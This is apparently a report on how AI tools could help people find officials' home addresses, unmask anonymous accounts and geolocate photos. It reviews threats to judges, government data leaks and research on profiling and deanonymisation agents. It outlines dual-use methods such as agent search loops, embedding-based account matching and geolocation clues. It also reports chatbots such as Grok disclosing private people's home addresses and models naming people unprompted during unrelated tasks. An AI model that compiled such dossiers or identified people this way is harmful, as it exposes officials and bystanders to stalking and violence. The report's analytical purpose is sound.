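Unlike a shooter, a swatter doesn't have to travel to the house and can target officials while in another country, as the ring led by the Romanian Thomasz Szabo did. The ring was active nearly two years before ChatGPT's release. It is the clearest evidence that a small group could collect officials' home addresses in bulk with the older tools, although published accounts don't cover how the members divided the research or how many addresses they got wrong.

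Some federal judges have received hundreds of threatening voicemails and had police come to their homes because of false emergency calls, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The price of public life*, which summarises a CBS News investigation.

Sending unordered pizza is a quieter version of the same tactic. Someone orders a pizza to a judge's home, and the delivery driver knows nothing about the hoax. No law officer has to believe a false story. The delivery can look like a mistake, but to the judge it means that a stranger who may be hostile knows the address. The hoaxes could also lure officials to the front door for an attack (The Washington Times, 2026). Judges have reason to take that risk seriously, because Den Hollander got to the Salas family's door by posing as a delivery driver.

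Some senders have referred to the murder of Salas's son by putting his name on the order. John McConnell, the chief federal judge in Rhode Island, received one of these pizzas in 2025, and several other judges received deliveries under the same name, according to Rogin and Anderson of PBS News Hour. Earlier that year, McConnell had temporarily blocked the Trump administration's freeze on billions of dollars in federal funding. He told the reporters that people had also threatened his wife and doxxed another member of his family.

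People often call these deliveries "pizza doxxing", although the sender may never have published the address. A judge who receives one learns that somebody has the address, but not whether that person has shared it.

In March 2026 the director of the Marshals Service, Gadyaces Serralta, told The Washington Times that the agency was investigating the deliveries with help from the FBI and the CIA. He said he was very satisfied with the investigation's progress but announced no arrests. Salas has criticised the Justice Department's leaders for not publicly promising to prosecute whoever is responsible.

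The pizza deliveries seem to have gone mainly to judges who had ruled against the Trump administration. More than five dozen such judges were getting enhanced online protection by August 2025, according to *Judges who rule against Trump are getting 'pizza doxings'* (2025), which cites a letter to Congress from two Trump-appointed judges. Until investigators name a suspect, nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether one group has a long list of judges' addresses or many people have copied the idea.

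### Leaks

On October 28, 2026, an activist group calling itself the Department of Peace released data on more than 41,000 employees and contractors of the U.S. Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the immigration and border agencies. The group said it got in through the single sign-on service that staff use to reach internal systems. It passed the files to a nonprofit that publishes leaked data, and a Swiss hacker made them into a searchable database. The Washington Post's *Hackers identify thousands of DHS employees in massive data breach* (2026) reports that current and former officials confirmed the data was authentic. The Post's reporters used the contact details to reach officers in three parts of the country, who said nobody had yet told them about the breach.

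The leaked data includes names, offices, assignments, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of the people work in surveillance and human intelligence, according to Reuters' *Leak website releases data on thousands of US Homeland Security employees* (2026). Neither outlet lists home addresses among the data. Someone who wanted to visit an agent would probably still have to find the address through public records or a broker, but the leak gives them a name to search for.

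Many of these people had been hard to find because their names were not public. Immigration officers began wearing masks in 2025 to hide their identities, and their agency has long declined to publish a full list of its staff. The breach removed that protection from tens of thousands of people at once, including undercover investigators, and none of them could have prevented it by being careful online. John Sandweg, who ran Immigration and Customs Enforcement under President Obama, called it a "nightmare scenario".

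The publishers defend the release as oversight. The nonprofit's co-founder, Emma Best, said the database identifies many of the people who shape and run DHS policy and is not an indiscriminate staff directory. Advocacy groups have long argued that secrecy protects officers with troubled records. These are serious arguments for naming people who exercise power, but they apply much better to the department's senior officials than to 41,000 employees and contractors. The hackers also undercut the defence by presenting the release as retaliation. After quoting the Homeland Security secretary's remark about "turning up the heat", they wrote, "This is what happens to ICE when you do that."

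Reuters reported that it was the third big leak of U.S. government data to make headlines in about a month. In September a hacking group called ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen job and medical details of thousands of FBI employees, and The Washington Post reported concerns that the theft had also exposed home addresses. The Defense Department faced a class action over a breach affecting millions of current and former military personnel.

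Leaked government personnel files can reveal who works undercover. Data brokers can sell only what someone was willing to put on record, and they have no reliable source for that information. Once someone publishes a stolen personnel file in searchable form, people can use it much like an open record, whatever the law says about how the thief got it.

### How hard it was

Before AI, finding an official's home address was usually easy and cheap if the official's name was public. Roske made a few dozen searches and mapped the homes of four Supreme Court justices, who are among the most closely guarded officials in the country. Den Hollander, working alone, compiled files on at least two judges. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, told Bloomberg Law in 2023 that anyone could go online and get a judge's personal information, and that there was "nothing the marshals can do about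 that".

These cases probably make finding an official's home look easier than it was, because they come from people who succeeded. Someone who searched for a judge's house, found an old address and gave up would leave no court file. Some officials must have been hard to find, such as those who had recently moved or had kept their names off the usual records, but we can't tell from these cases how many there were. None of these attacks involved an election official or a serving prosecutor, so the lesson applies to them only if their addresses are in the same kinds of records, which is a fair assumption for anyone who owns a home or votes.

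Attackers had other ways to find a home if a search failed. Argote may have followed Wilkinson home, and news coverage of protesters outside a justice's house showed viewers the house.

Finding the address was therefore seldom the obstacle. Two deputy marshals stopped Roske at the kerb, but the Marshals can't post guards at every judge's home. Compiling Den Hollander's dossier was harder than finding an address. He needed patience to learn a family's routines and gather them into one file, and he had to do some of the work from a car down the street.

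## What can AI find out about a person whose name is known?

An AI agent can now do much of the desk work behind a dossier like the one Den Hollander kept on Judge Salas. It can start from a name and a job, which are public for any judge, elected prosecutor or senior election official. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such an agent and measured how well it worked on people who had agreed to take part.

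### How an agent builds a profile

The agent starts with a person's name and their employer or university. A language model turns those into search queries, and a search engine returns short excerpts from web pages. The model scores each excerpt on whether it seems to be about the right person, whether it contains anything new, and whether the page looks likely to lead to more information. The agent opens only the pages that score well, because reading every result in full would take far more computation.

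From each page it opens, the agent extracts the passages about the target, along with any images and links. It checks again that the page isn't about a namesake, then compares the new details with the profile so far. It can add a fact, replace an outdated one, or delete one that the new evidence contradicts. A vision-language model reads any text in the photos and looks for clues to where they were taken. At the end of each round, the agent reviews the whole profile and uses what is missing to plan the next round of searches.

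The agent finds some details stated outright, such as an email address, and infers others from a single page. For example, someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

The most intrusive findings come from combining pages. One volunteer's homepage linked to a social media account about hobbies. No single post was sensitive, but together the posts showed cafés near the volunteer's workplace in one city, weekends in another, and meals at expensive restaurants in both. From these the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, and the volunteer confirmed all three. Judging by the description, the agent identified the home's city but not its street.

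An agent can therefore replace some of the watching that Den Hollander did in person if the target posts often and tags places, but it has much less information to use if the target posts nothing.

### What the agent found

For the main test, Chen and colleagues randomly chose 30 first authors of papers at a recent computer science conference. The agent received only each person's name and main affiliation, and the researchers manually checked every fact it returned. Three computer science doctoral students, whom the paper calls "human experts", did the same job without the agent.

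| Who did the search | Facts per person | Share correct | Correct facts (approx.) | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 89 | 21 |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 80 | 14 |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 65 | 5 |
| Agent using Qwen3 Coder | 19 | 78% | 15 | 2 |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 15 | 18 |

The fourth column multiplies the two before it. A profile by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, cost less than $3.

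With the three stronger models, the agent found roughly four to six times as many correct facts as the students did. It also made mistakes, while the students made none. A typical GPT-4.1 profile contained about 21 false statements. Accuracy was 95% for claims about location, but only about 50% for claims about careers and about 20% for claims about personality and beliefs. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how far an attacker could trust any one detail.

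The comparison probably overstates the agent's ability, because the students were not professional investigators and people compiling a profile by hand may not bother to list every paper and prize. Accomplishments and "digital footprint" (profile links and public posts) were the largest categories of facts the agent found, and an attacker would have little use for most of these facts.

Most of the agent's advantage came from repeated searching. Without web access, GPT-4o offered fewer than four details per person, and none were correct. With search it gave about eight, 71% of them correct. Adding a reasoning mode raised that to nine, 92% of them correct. Inside the agent, the same model produced 70 details, also 92% correct, but refused 30% of the requests. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, saw a similar benefit from search when they gave newer models the reverse task of naming an anonymous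 interviewee.

Chen and colleagues could measure the agent's precision but not its recall. They defined its goal as finding as much public information about a person as possible, and nobody has a complete list of that information to check against. The students' 15 facts show that the agent found more than a quick human search would, but they don't show how much it missed.

A second test used 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of the facts about themselves. That is well above the 79% the researchers had recorded for the same model, perhaps because people can recognise true details about themselves that an outsider can't verify. The agent found a third fewer facts than in the first test, which suggests that computer scientists are somewhat easier to profile than other people.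 People who volunteer for a privacy audit may also differ from those who would refuse one.

### How far this applies to officials

Academics want strangers to find their work, so they keep homepages, link them to their other accounts and list their whole careers. University and academic websites supplied much of what the agent found. Judges have less reason to publish such details, and most state judges in McDermott and colleagues' survey said they limited their personal information online. Officials leave other traces, such as news coverage, campaign websites and property records. The agent might do well with those, but the study didn't test this.

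The study also didn't measure how often the agent found a usable home address. Chen and colleagues grouped current location, home address and past addresses into one category, in which 80% to 95% of the agent's claims were correct, depending on the model. Naming the right city counted as correct, just as naming the right street would. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker doesn't need an explicit address because the agent can piece together equally sensitive information, but their only detailed example is the commuting volunteer.

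In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, web-searching agents collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026). Their accuracy with home addresses may be closer to the lower figure, because home addresses, like phone numbers, change and often appear under the wrong person's name.

The three stronger models in the table came out between May 2024 and April 2025, and AI agents have since become much better at long tasks. A current model would probably find more about the same 30 people, unless it refused.

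### Do chatbots hand over home addresses?

An attacker doesn't need to build an agent if an ordinary chatbot will supply the address. In December 2025, the technology site Futurism tested this by giving the free web version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asking for their addresses (Dupré, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*).

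Grok gave a correct, current home address for ten of them, a former home address for seven others, and an accurate work address for four. In about a dozen cases it returned details of other people, often a list of those with the same name and their addresses. It refused once. Grok also provided, without being asked, phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests.

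Someone who relied on Grok's answers would have found the right house less than a third of the time. Officials may be easier to identify than the people in this test, because an attacker usually knows a judge's city and approximate age and can use them to rule out other people with the same name.

Grok was at least partly repeating data brokers' listings. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, points out that Futurism's screenshots credited a broker for some of the addresses. Grok's mistakes were also typical of brokers' listings. Grok's contribution was to search several cluttered sites at once and combine the results in one free answer.

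xAI did not reply to Futurism's request for comment. Its terms of service already banned using Grok to violate a person's privacy, but the published description of the model's safety filters didn't list requests for personal information among the harmful ones. Days later, in a follow-up test, Grok would not help a reporter meet a professional athlete at his house but still gave information about the house and where he lived, according to Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*. A refusal to help with a visit is of little use if the answer also indicates where to go.

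xAI does not appear to have announced a fix. The only sign of a change comes from a journalist who tested several chatbots on his own name. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, reports that Grok refused to give his phone number even when he said it was a matter of life and death. Claude, Gemini and Perplexity refused too. But Grok had also recognised that he was asking about himself, and one request for a phone number says little about how it now handles other people's addresses.

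ChatGPT had refused in Futurism's test, but it gave Novak's former address and an old phone number. Both seem to have come from an online PDF of a public-records request he had sent to a federal agency in 2016. Deleting his details from every data broker would not have removed that document. When he asked for another number, ChatGPT gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

Chatbots can also help indirectly. In January 2026 Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", without naming anyone. All four refused, though the question gave them no name to look up. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he could find an address. Gemini named several people-search sites. ChatGPT described the kinds of public record and broker that hold addresses, noted that the law protects some people, such as judges, and named brokers only when he asked for a list.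 Sherman acknowledges that an ordinary search engine would find the same sites, so this help gives an attacker very little advantage.

Chen and colleagues ran a related test on the AI features built into major social platforms, giving each one ten random usernames. Most produced fairly complete profiles, while those in WeChat and Reddit declined. The researchers reported the problem to the companies whose systems had produced profiles. Five replied, including X, which uses Grok, but only the workplace app Feishu indicated it would take further action.

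These tests are small, and the answers seem to vary with the wording, the date and the product. A larger study may help. In May, doctoral student Yael Eiger and two collaborators were still investigating how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

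No published test appears to have measured how often chatbots give out the home addresses of judges, prosecutors or election officials. The closest thing to one is a March 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers posed as people planning violent attacks, and their imagined targets included a politician. Eight of the ten chatbots they tried helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That help included things like maps of a school campus, so the figure doesn't show how often chatbots give out home addresses.

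The federal courts are well placed to run that test because they already hold the details of judges enrolled in their data-removal programme. With the consent of some of those judges, the courts could ask the main chatbots about them by name and check the answers against those details.

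## Can AI put a name to an anonymous account or text?

AI models can now often name the person behind an anonymous account or text if that person has left enough information about themselves elsewhere. In published tests, models correctly named between about 3% and two thirds of people. Much of that difference depends on whom the researchers tested. The easiest people to identify are academics and software engineers with long public records, who are very different from a poll worker using an alias on a local forum.

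### Matching before language models

Removing names from records has never guaranteed anonymity. According to Wen and Li, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that postcode, birth date and sex together single out about 87% of people in the United States. Anyone with a list that links those details to names, such as a voter roll, can match it to the records to identify people.

Similarly, in 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some film ratings that Netflix had released without customers' names to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their program gave obscure films more weight than hits, because two people seldom rate the same obscure film at about the same time.

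Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents in place of the hand-built program. They took a few ratings from each of 1,000 Netflix users, blurred the scores and dates, and had the agents find the same person in the pool. With eight ratings, the old program and the agents all found at least 97% of the users. With two, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 found 79%, against 56% to 60% for the old program. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found 53%, and its results varied widely between runs. The agents weren't reliably better at matching, but nobody had to design and tune a program for them.

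Those attacks worked on tidy data, but Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary comments. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that builds whole profiles this way using four agents: one plans, one collects posts, one picks out personal details and one resolves contradictions. It extracted an average of 86 details from each of 250 very active Reddit users. One person revealed their height by worrying about whether they would fit into a small sports car.

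Du and colleagues still had to work manually to get from a profile to a name. They took the ten users whose profiles looked most identifying and ran the details through LinkedIn's search filters. That left fewer than five candidates for each user, and exactly one for a user whose location, occupation, education and sex were enough to single them out. The researchers didn't know the users' real identities, so they could check that match only by seeing that the user's age and language also fitted. In a separate test on Twitter accounts, building a profile took about 30 seconds and cost 59 cents, against roughly an hour for a person.

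### How the matching works now

Lermen and colleagues automated that last step. They describe their method in four stages.

In the first stage, extract, a language model reads everything an account has posted and writes a short summary of what the posts reveal about the person. The search stage turns each summary into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software can then quickly compare one person with tens of thousands of candidates and keep the closest. In the reason stage, a stronger model reads the shortlist, weighs the details against each other, and picks one candidate or none. The last stage, calibrate, gives each match a confidence score and discards any below a chosen cut-off.

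The main test started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, after a model had removed names and links from the accounts. A judge's opponent would also start with a known person and look for a hidden account. With the cut-off set so that 99% of the matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of the accounts. A version of the Netflix attack adapted to careers and employers found 0.1%. Search alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having a model read the shortlist.

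The 45.1% may not be very stable, since Lermen and colleagues give 33% elsewhere in the paper for the same pool and precision. The 0.1% also understates the older method, which Narayanan and Shmatikov designed for ratings. But when the researchers turned to film discussions on Reddit, which are closer to the data it was designed for, the older method still found almost nobody at high precision. The new method found 8.5% of users at 90% precision. That share was 3% among people who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts and 48% among those who had mentioned ten or more.

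Lermen and colleagues' agent, which named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, searched the web instead of a fixed list of candidates. They also tested it on two small groups of Reddit users. It correctly named 13 of 25 academics and misidentified five others. It correctly named only nine of 36 people discussing software careers, probably because much of what they wrote could have come from any programmer, and it misidentified one.

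### Larger pools

A larger pool of candidates makes it more likely that one of them resembles the target by chance. Lermen and colleagues measured this effect by running the LinkedIn test on pools of different sizes, always with the cut-off set for 90% precision.

| Accounts in the pool | Found, with reasoning | Found, search only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| 89,000 | 55% | 27% |
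| 1 million (projected) | 45% | 12% |
| 100 million (projected) | 27% | 0% |

The full method loses about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the candidate pool. The last two rows are rough guesses because they extend a straight line well past the data. Smaller pools may matter more for officials, because someone who already suspects that an account belongs to a person at a particular courthouse has a few hundred candidates to consider.

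### When most accounts have no match

Every LinkedIn profile in that test had a matching account somewhere in the pool. On a real forum most accounts have no match to find, which lowers precision. In Lermen and colleagues' own notation, the formula from the first section is:

precision = πTPR / (πTPR + πFMR + (1 − π)FPIR)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match, and TPR, the true positive rate, is recall. FMR, the false match rate, is the share of accounts with a match that get a wrong name. FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of accounts without a match that get any name.

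Suppose a tool gives the right name for 50% of accounts that have a match and a wrong name for 3% of them. It also gives a name for 1% of accounts that have no match. If someone runs it on 20,000 forum accounts that all have a match, it gives 10,000 right names and 600 wrong ones, so 94% of the names it gives are right.

Now suppose the attacker is looking for court staff and only 200 of the accounts, one in 100, belong to them. The tool names 100 of those correctly and six wrongly. It also wrongly gives a staff member's name to 198 of the other 19,800 accounts. Only 100 of its 304 answers are right, so precision drops to about 33%.

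An attacker can respond by raising the cut-off. In a test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that their method would still find about 9% of identifiable users at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is fragile because it requires the method to wrongly name fewer than about one in a million accounts without a match, and the test contained only 5,000 such accounts. Presumably none of them received a name at that cut-off, but zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true error rate as high as one in 1,700. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would reduce precision to about 8%.

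### Naming someone from an interview, or from a single text

Wen and Li built a test set of 822 fictional interviews so that they would know the correct identity behind each one. Each interview is based on a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identity and linked to a website about themselves. A language model wrote an interview in which that person discusses using AI at work, with hints about their career but no name. The researchers ran 15 combinations of model and settings on the transcripts.

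The best five configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews, and two of those five used open-weight models. When the search results included a page naming the right person, the agents chose that person 91% of the time. The main difficulty was finding such a page, which the best configuration did for only 53% of the interviews.

Without web access, three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. When search was available, some models often searched for the right name before it had appeared in any result, using the web to confirm a guess.

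Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested whether models can name the author of a single text from memory, without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. The best evidence comes from 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote anonymously for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The reviews were never published, so the models cannot have memorised who wrote which. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of them.

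On Reddit, the same model gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 recent comments. Its accuracy was 69% for comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in that community over the past year, and 2% for comments by people who had not posted there at all. An older Anthropic model, released less than two months earlier, got 17% right overall. This ability would let someone connect a comment from a clerk's throwaway account to the clerk's main account, if the clerk used the main one heavily, but it would not by itself reveal the clerk's real name.

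The models depend on having seen a lot of the author's writing. Desai and colleagues had Fable 5.2 rate its familiarity with each reviewer from 0 to 3. It correctly attributed none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. Letting the model reason for longer raised its accuracy from 8% to 38% on Reddit accounts it was only slightly familiar with.

Supplying the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers also raised accuracy on a sample of the reviews from 55% to 76%, even though some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

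### When nobody asked for a name

An AI system can also identify someone while doing a task that has nothing to do with identification. Ko and colleagues built a benchmark, InferLink, to measure this. Each test has two tables of ten records, one anonymised and one not, and one person appears in both. In the harmless version, the user might ask whether customers who write many reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the person who appeared in both tables in 77% of these cases, o4-mini (an older OpenAI model) in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%.

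When the user did want to find whoever was in both tables, the rates were 92%, 48% and 85%. GPT-5 could evidently make the link but seldom did so unprompted. Instructions to protect privacy cut these rates sharply, as in Wen and Li's test, but could also make the models less useful.

Real spreadsheets would probably produce fewer of these accidents, because ten rows make an overlap easy to spot and the task required the model to compare the tables. But they could still happen in a public office. For example, an election office might collect anonymous staff reports of threats and have an AI system compare them with personnel records to decide which sites need guards. The answer could include the name of someone who had been promised anonymity.

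### Whom the researchers tested

Most of the people in these studies had already made themselves easy to find. Lermen and colleagues' Hacker News users had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers' edited versions of the accounts still included employers, cities and colleagues. Wen and Li's subjects had volunteered to answer strangers' questions. Du and colleagues searched for their ten best prospects. Researchers have little choice, because they can only check an answer if they know who the person is, and people who take care to stay anonymous don't reveal their identity.

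Another test by Wen and Li gives a rough measure of how much this matters. They ran their agents on 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. They counted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs, and 43 interviews (3.4%) passed. That is far below 48%, though the two tests differ in other ways and nobody can confirm the 43 matches. People who describe distinctive work are easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues picked 33 scientists from the same collection who had talked about their past research, and judged that their agent had correctly named nine.

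Lermen and colleagues expect lower recall for the average user, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be the same, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about ordinary people than about the test subjects. This argument is reasonable but limited, because an attacker can't tell how well calibrated a tool is without known answers to check it against, and Wen and Li found that calibration varied a lot. When DeepSeek-V4 Flash, an open-weight model, marked its answers "very high" confidence, 99% were right with web search and 55% without it.

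Officials differ widely in how much public information there is about them. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) tested search records prepared for the EU's Digital Markets Act and deliberately targeted people with plenty of public information about them. It gives the example of lawyers, whose detailed online biographies make them easier to match to search queries. Judges and prosecutors are lawyers, and their careers are on the public record. A poll worker who serves one day a year, however, may have nothing online that connects them with elections.

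### Wrong names

Only 18% to 45% of the names offered by Wen and Li's six strongest agents were right. Among the names marked as high confidence, 89% to 97% were right. A careful attacker would use this filter, but someone in a hurry to name a judge's anonymous clerk might take the first answer.

The mistakes also tend to point to real people. When Wen and Li's agents failed despite having the right person in their search results, they named a specific other person 82% of the time.

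In Desai and colleagues' tests, only 0.3% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers were both wrong and marked at least 80% certain, compared with 5.1% for an open-weight DeepSeek model. The lower rate helps bystanders, who could be wrongly named, only if people use the better model.

AI can also be used to forge a person's writing. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 imitate particular Reddit users' comments from only a username and the name of the community. They then asked the same model who had written the fakes. For 166 accounts that it knew well and had recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one fake to the imitated user 45% of the time. The study didn't test whether people would be fooled. But someone who wanted to discredit an official with a long posting history could anonymously publish an offensive comment in the official's style, then cite an AI system's attribution as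 evidence that the official wrote it.

### Which officials this touches

The LinkedIn test most closely matches the situation of a judge, prosecutor or senior election official with a pseudonymous account. Its results suggest that an account with years of posts about work, places and hobbies is at real risk of being identified. If only the owner's friends can read the account, these tools have no text to analyze. Judges also sign a great deal of published writing, which could make them easier for a model to identify. But none of the studies tested judges, and a formal opinion that clerks helped to draft may not sound much like the judge's casual posts.

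Stylometry, which identifies writers by habits such as how often they use "of" or "which", can be used on staff who write without a byline, and it doesn't need a language model. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (Iakovlev and Littvay, 2026) applied it to 1,109 legal reports by 282 analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members of Congress. Reports by the most prolific analysts fell into clearly separate groups. In the service's wider collection, a report resembled its author's work on other topics more than it resembled other analysts' work on the same topic. The method did equally well on reports from Hungary's ombudsman.

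It failed to tell speechwriters apart, probably because speeches go through so much editing. It also only sorts documents into groups, so putting a name to a group requires at least one document by a known author.

The danger to whistleblowers comes mostly from people close to them, such as their employer. A newspaper reader trying to identify the court employee who wrote an anonymous complaint has little to go on if that employee has never published anything, but the employer has a staff list and years of emails. Lermen and colleagues tested something comparable by splitting Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later set, at least a year apart, and matching the two. Among 10,000 candidates, their method matched 67% of users at 90% precision. Work emails and a complaint to an inspector would differ more than two sets of Reddit comments, which would make matching harder, but a courthouse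 has far fewer than 10,000 employees, which would make it easier. A complaint may also describe events that only a handful of people saw, which can identify the whistleblower without any AI.

Witnesses may be somewhat safer in court documents than these results suggest. Lermen and colleagues report that even the best language models struggled when Nyffenegger and colleagues tested them on anonymised court decisions in 2024, although they did well on Wikipedia pages. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the tests that let agents search the web have mostly used interviews and forum posts. If a witness has also discussed the case online under an alias, a searcher can compare those posts with the court document.

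### Unmasking people who send threats

The same tools could help identify people who threaten officials. Someone who threatens a judge from a new account may have an older one full of personal details, and the Reddit comparison measured this kind of account linking. Investigators can often get an account's records from the platform with a court order, so AI would help most when the platform keeps no useful records or is in a country that ignores the request.

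No study covered here has tested whether AI can identify who sent a threatening message, and threats are poorly suited to it. Many are only a line or two long, and AI does worse on short texts. Fable 5.2 named the author for 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Some threats arrive by phone rather than in writing. A sender who posts little elsewhere would be as hard to find as any other user who rarely posts.

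Police face the same problem with rare matches. A detective who ran the invented tool above on 20,000 local accounts to find one sender would flag about 200 innocent people and have a 50% chance of flagging the sender. The results could be useful as leads to check against phone records or location data, but they would be a very bad basis for sending officers to someone's home. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use the ability to identify anonymous accounts against dissidents and journalists. A judge's angry supporters could use it too, and publishing the name they found would be doxxing, quite possibly of the wrong person.

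## Can AI tell where a photo was taken or who is in it?

AI models can often identify the city in an ordinary outdoor photo. In most recent tests on such photos, strong models placed roughly a sixth to a quarter of them within about a kilometre of the correct location, and seldom identified the exact building. Identifying a person from their face takes a different technology, face search, which compares the photo with a stored collection of pictures. It can be very accurate, but only if the collection includes the person.

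Geolocation is the main worry for judges, whose faces are already public, and face search for poll workers, whose names usually aren't widely known.

### How a model places a photo

Phones can save a photo's coordinates inside the image file. Researchers remove them before testing, so the model can use only the picture itself.

In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had models list the clues in each photo before guessing, then narrow the location from country to street with help from web search. They also read Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning for photos it had placed correctly. When its guess was within a kilometre, it had cited signs in 69% of cases, small pieces of street infrastructure in 66% and building architecture in 56%. When it got only the region right, it had mostly cited landscape type, plants and climate. Vegetation can narrow a photo to part of a country, but finding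 the street usually requires a sign or shopfront.

In one example, the photo looked down on a shopping street. The model identified the district, in Austin, Texas, from a few shop names, then inferred that the photo was taken from an upper floor of an apartment building, which it named. A photo taken from a window can therefore reveal where someone lives, even if the home isn't in the picture.

A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its guess, so hiding a clue is a better test of which clues it used. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a photo of a church in the Chinese city of Suzhou, and it named the church. After they covered the building's steel cross, it could name only the city. In photos with several good clues, covering one often made little difference.

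In a small set of American street scenes, the clues o3 used most were street layout and front-yard design. In photos of homes, models also used licence plates, street signs and rubbish bins. An official who crops the house number out of a photo may still leave many clues a model can use.

### Tests on photos of homes

Luo and colleagues built their main test, DoxBench, around photos that could expose someone's private life. They took 500 pictures with iPhones in six parts of California and posed for many of them themselves. They sorted the photos into three levels of risk:

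- **Low:** an identifiable person in a public place. The photo reveals where that person was at one moment.
- **Medium:** a home or its immediate surroundings, such as a fenced yard, with nobody as the main subject. The photo reveals somewhere the household keeps returning to.
- **High:** an identifiable person at a home.

They scored another 46 photos separately because the clues to the location appeared mainly in reflections, for example on a car.

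A guess counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the right spot, the radius California's privacy law uses to define sensitive location data. Gemini 2.5 Pro was this precise for 19.7% of the photos, GPT-5 for 17.4% and o3 for 14.7%. The 268 people recruited online, who could search the web but had little experience of geolocation, were this precise for 6.0%. With three guesses, Gemini and GPT-5 both reached 22%.

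Accuracy fell by an average of about 11 percentage points from low-risk to medium-risk photos, and by nearly three more points for high-risk photos. The photos that would do an official the most harm were therefore the hardest to geolocate, which makes sense because a back yard has fewer signs than a shopping street.

A "precise" answer narrows the location to a circle with a radius of 564 metres, which covers one square kilometre. In a suburb with 500 homes per square kilometre, that leaves about 500 houses. Gemini 2.5 Pro put only 32 photos in the right census block, which the researchers treat as street level.

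An early version of the paper reported that 60% of o3's guesses fell within a mile of the true location, a figure people still quote. A one-mile circle is about eight times as large as the circle used in the current version. The current version also describes a separate set of 50 street scenes from around the United States, on which o3 with web tools had a median error of 1.1 km. The 60% probably comes from that set or one like it. It is a reasonable estimate of how often o3 finds the right part of town from a street scene, but not of how often it finds the right house.

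### Why the figures differ

In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 located photos resembling social media posts much more accurately than generic street views. It came within 1 km for 61% of 1,000 social-media-style photos, but within 100 km for only 11.6% of 500 street views. About 85% of the social-media-style photos contained writing. The street views came from 225 countries and territories and often showed nothing distinctive.

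In *Mission*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) used their own step-by-step reasoning method to place 28.7% of photos within 1 km of where they were taken. They described the accuracy of the underlying models as often low in absolute terms.

*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, in October and November 2026. The table gives the best result on each set of photos by a general-purpose model, meaning one not built for geolocation, with one guess per photo.

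| Photos | Best general-purpose model | Share within 1 km | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 like social media posts, most with writing | GPT-4.1 | 61% | Grainge and colleagues |
| 525 ordinary outdoor photos, no landmarks | Gemini 3 Flash, guided | 26% | Shi and colleagues |
| 4,536 from the photo site Flickr | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | *Where or Who?* |
| About 450 Californian photos, many of homes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% (within 564 m) | Luo and colleagues |
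| 5,000 street views | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7% | *Where or Who?* |

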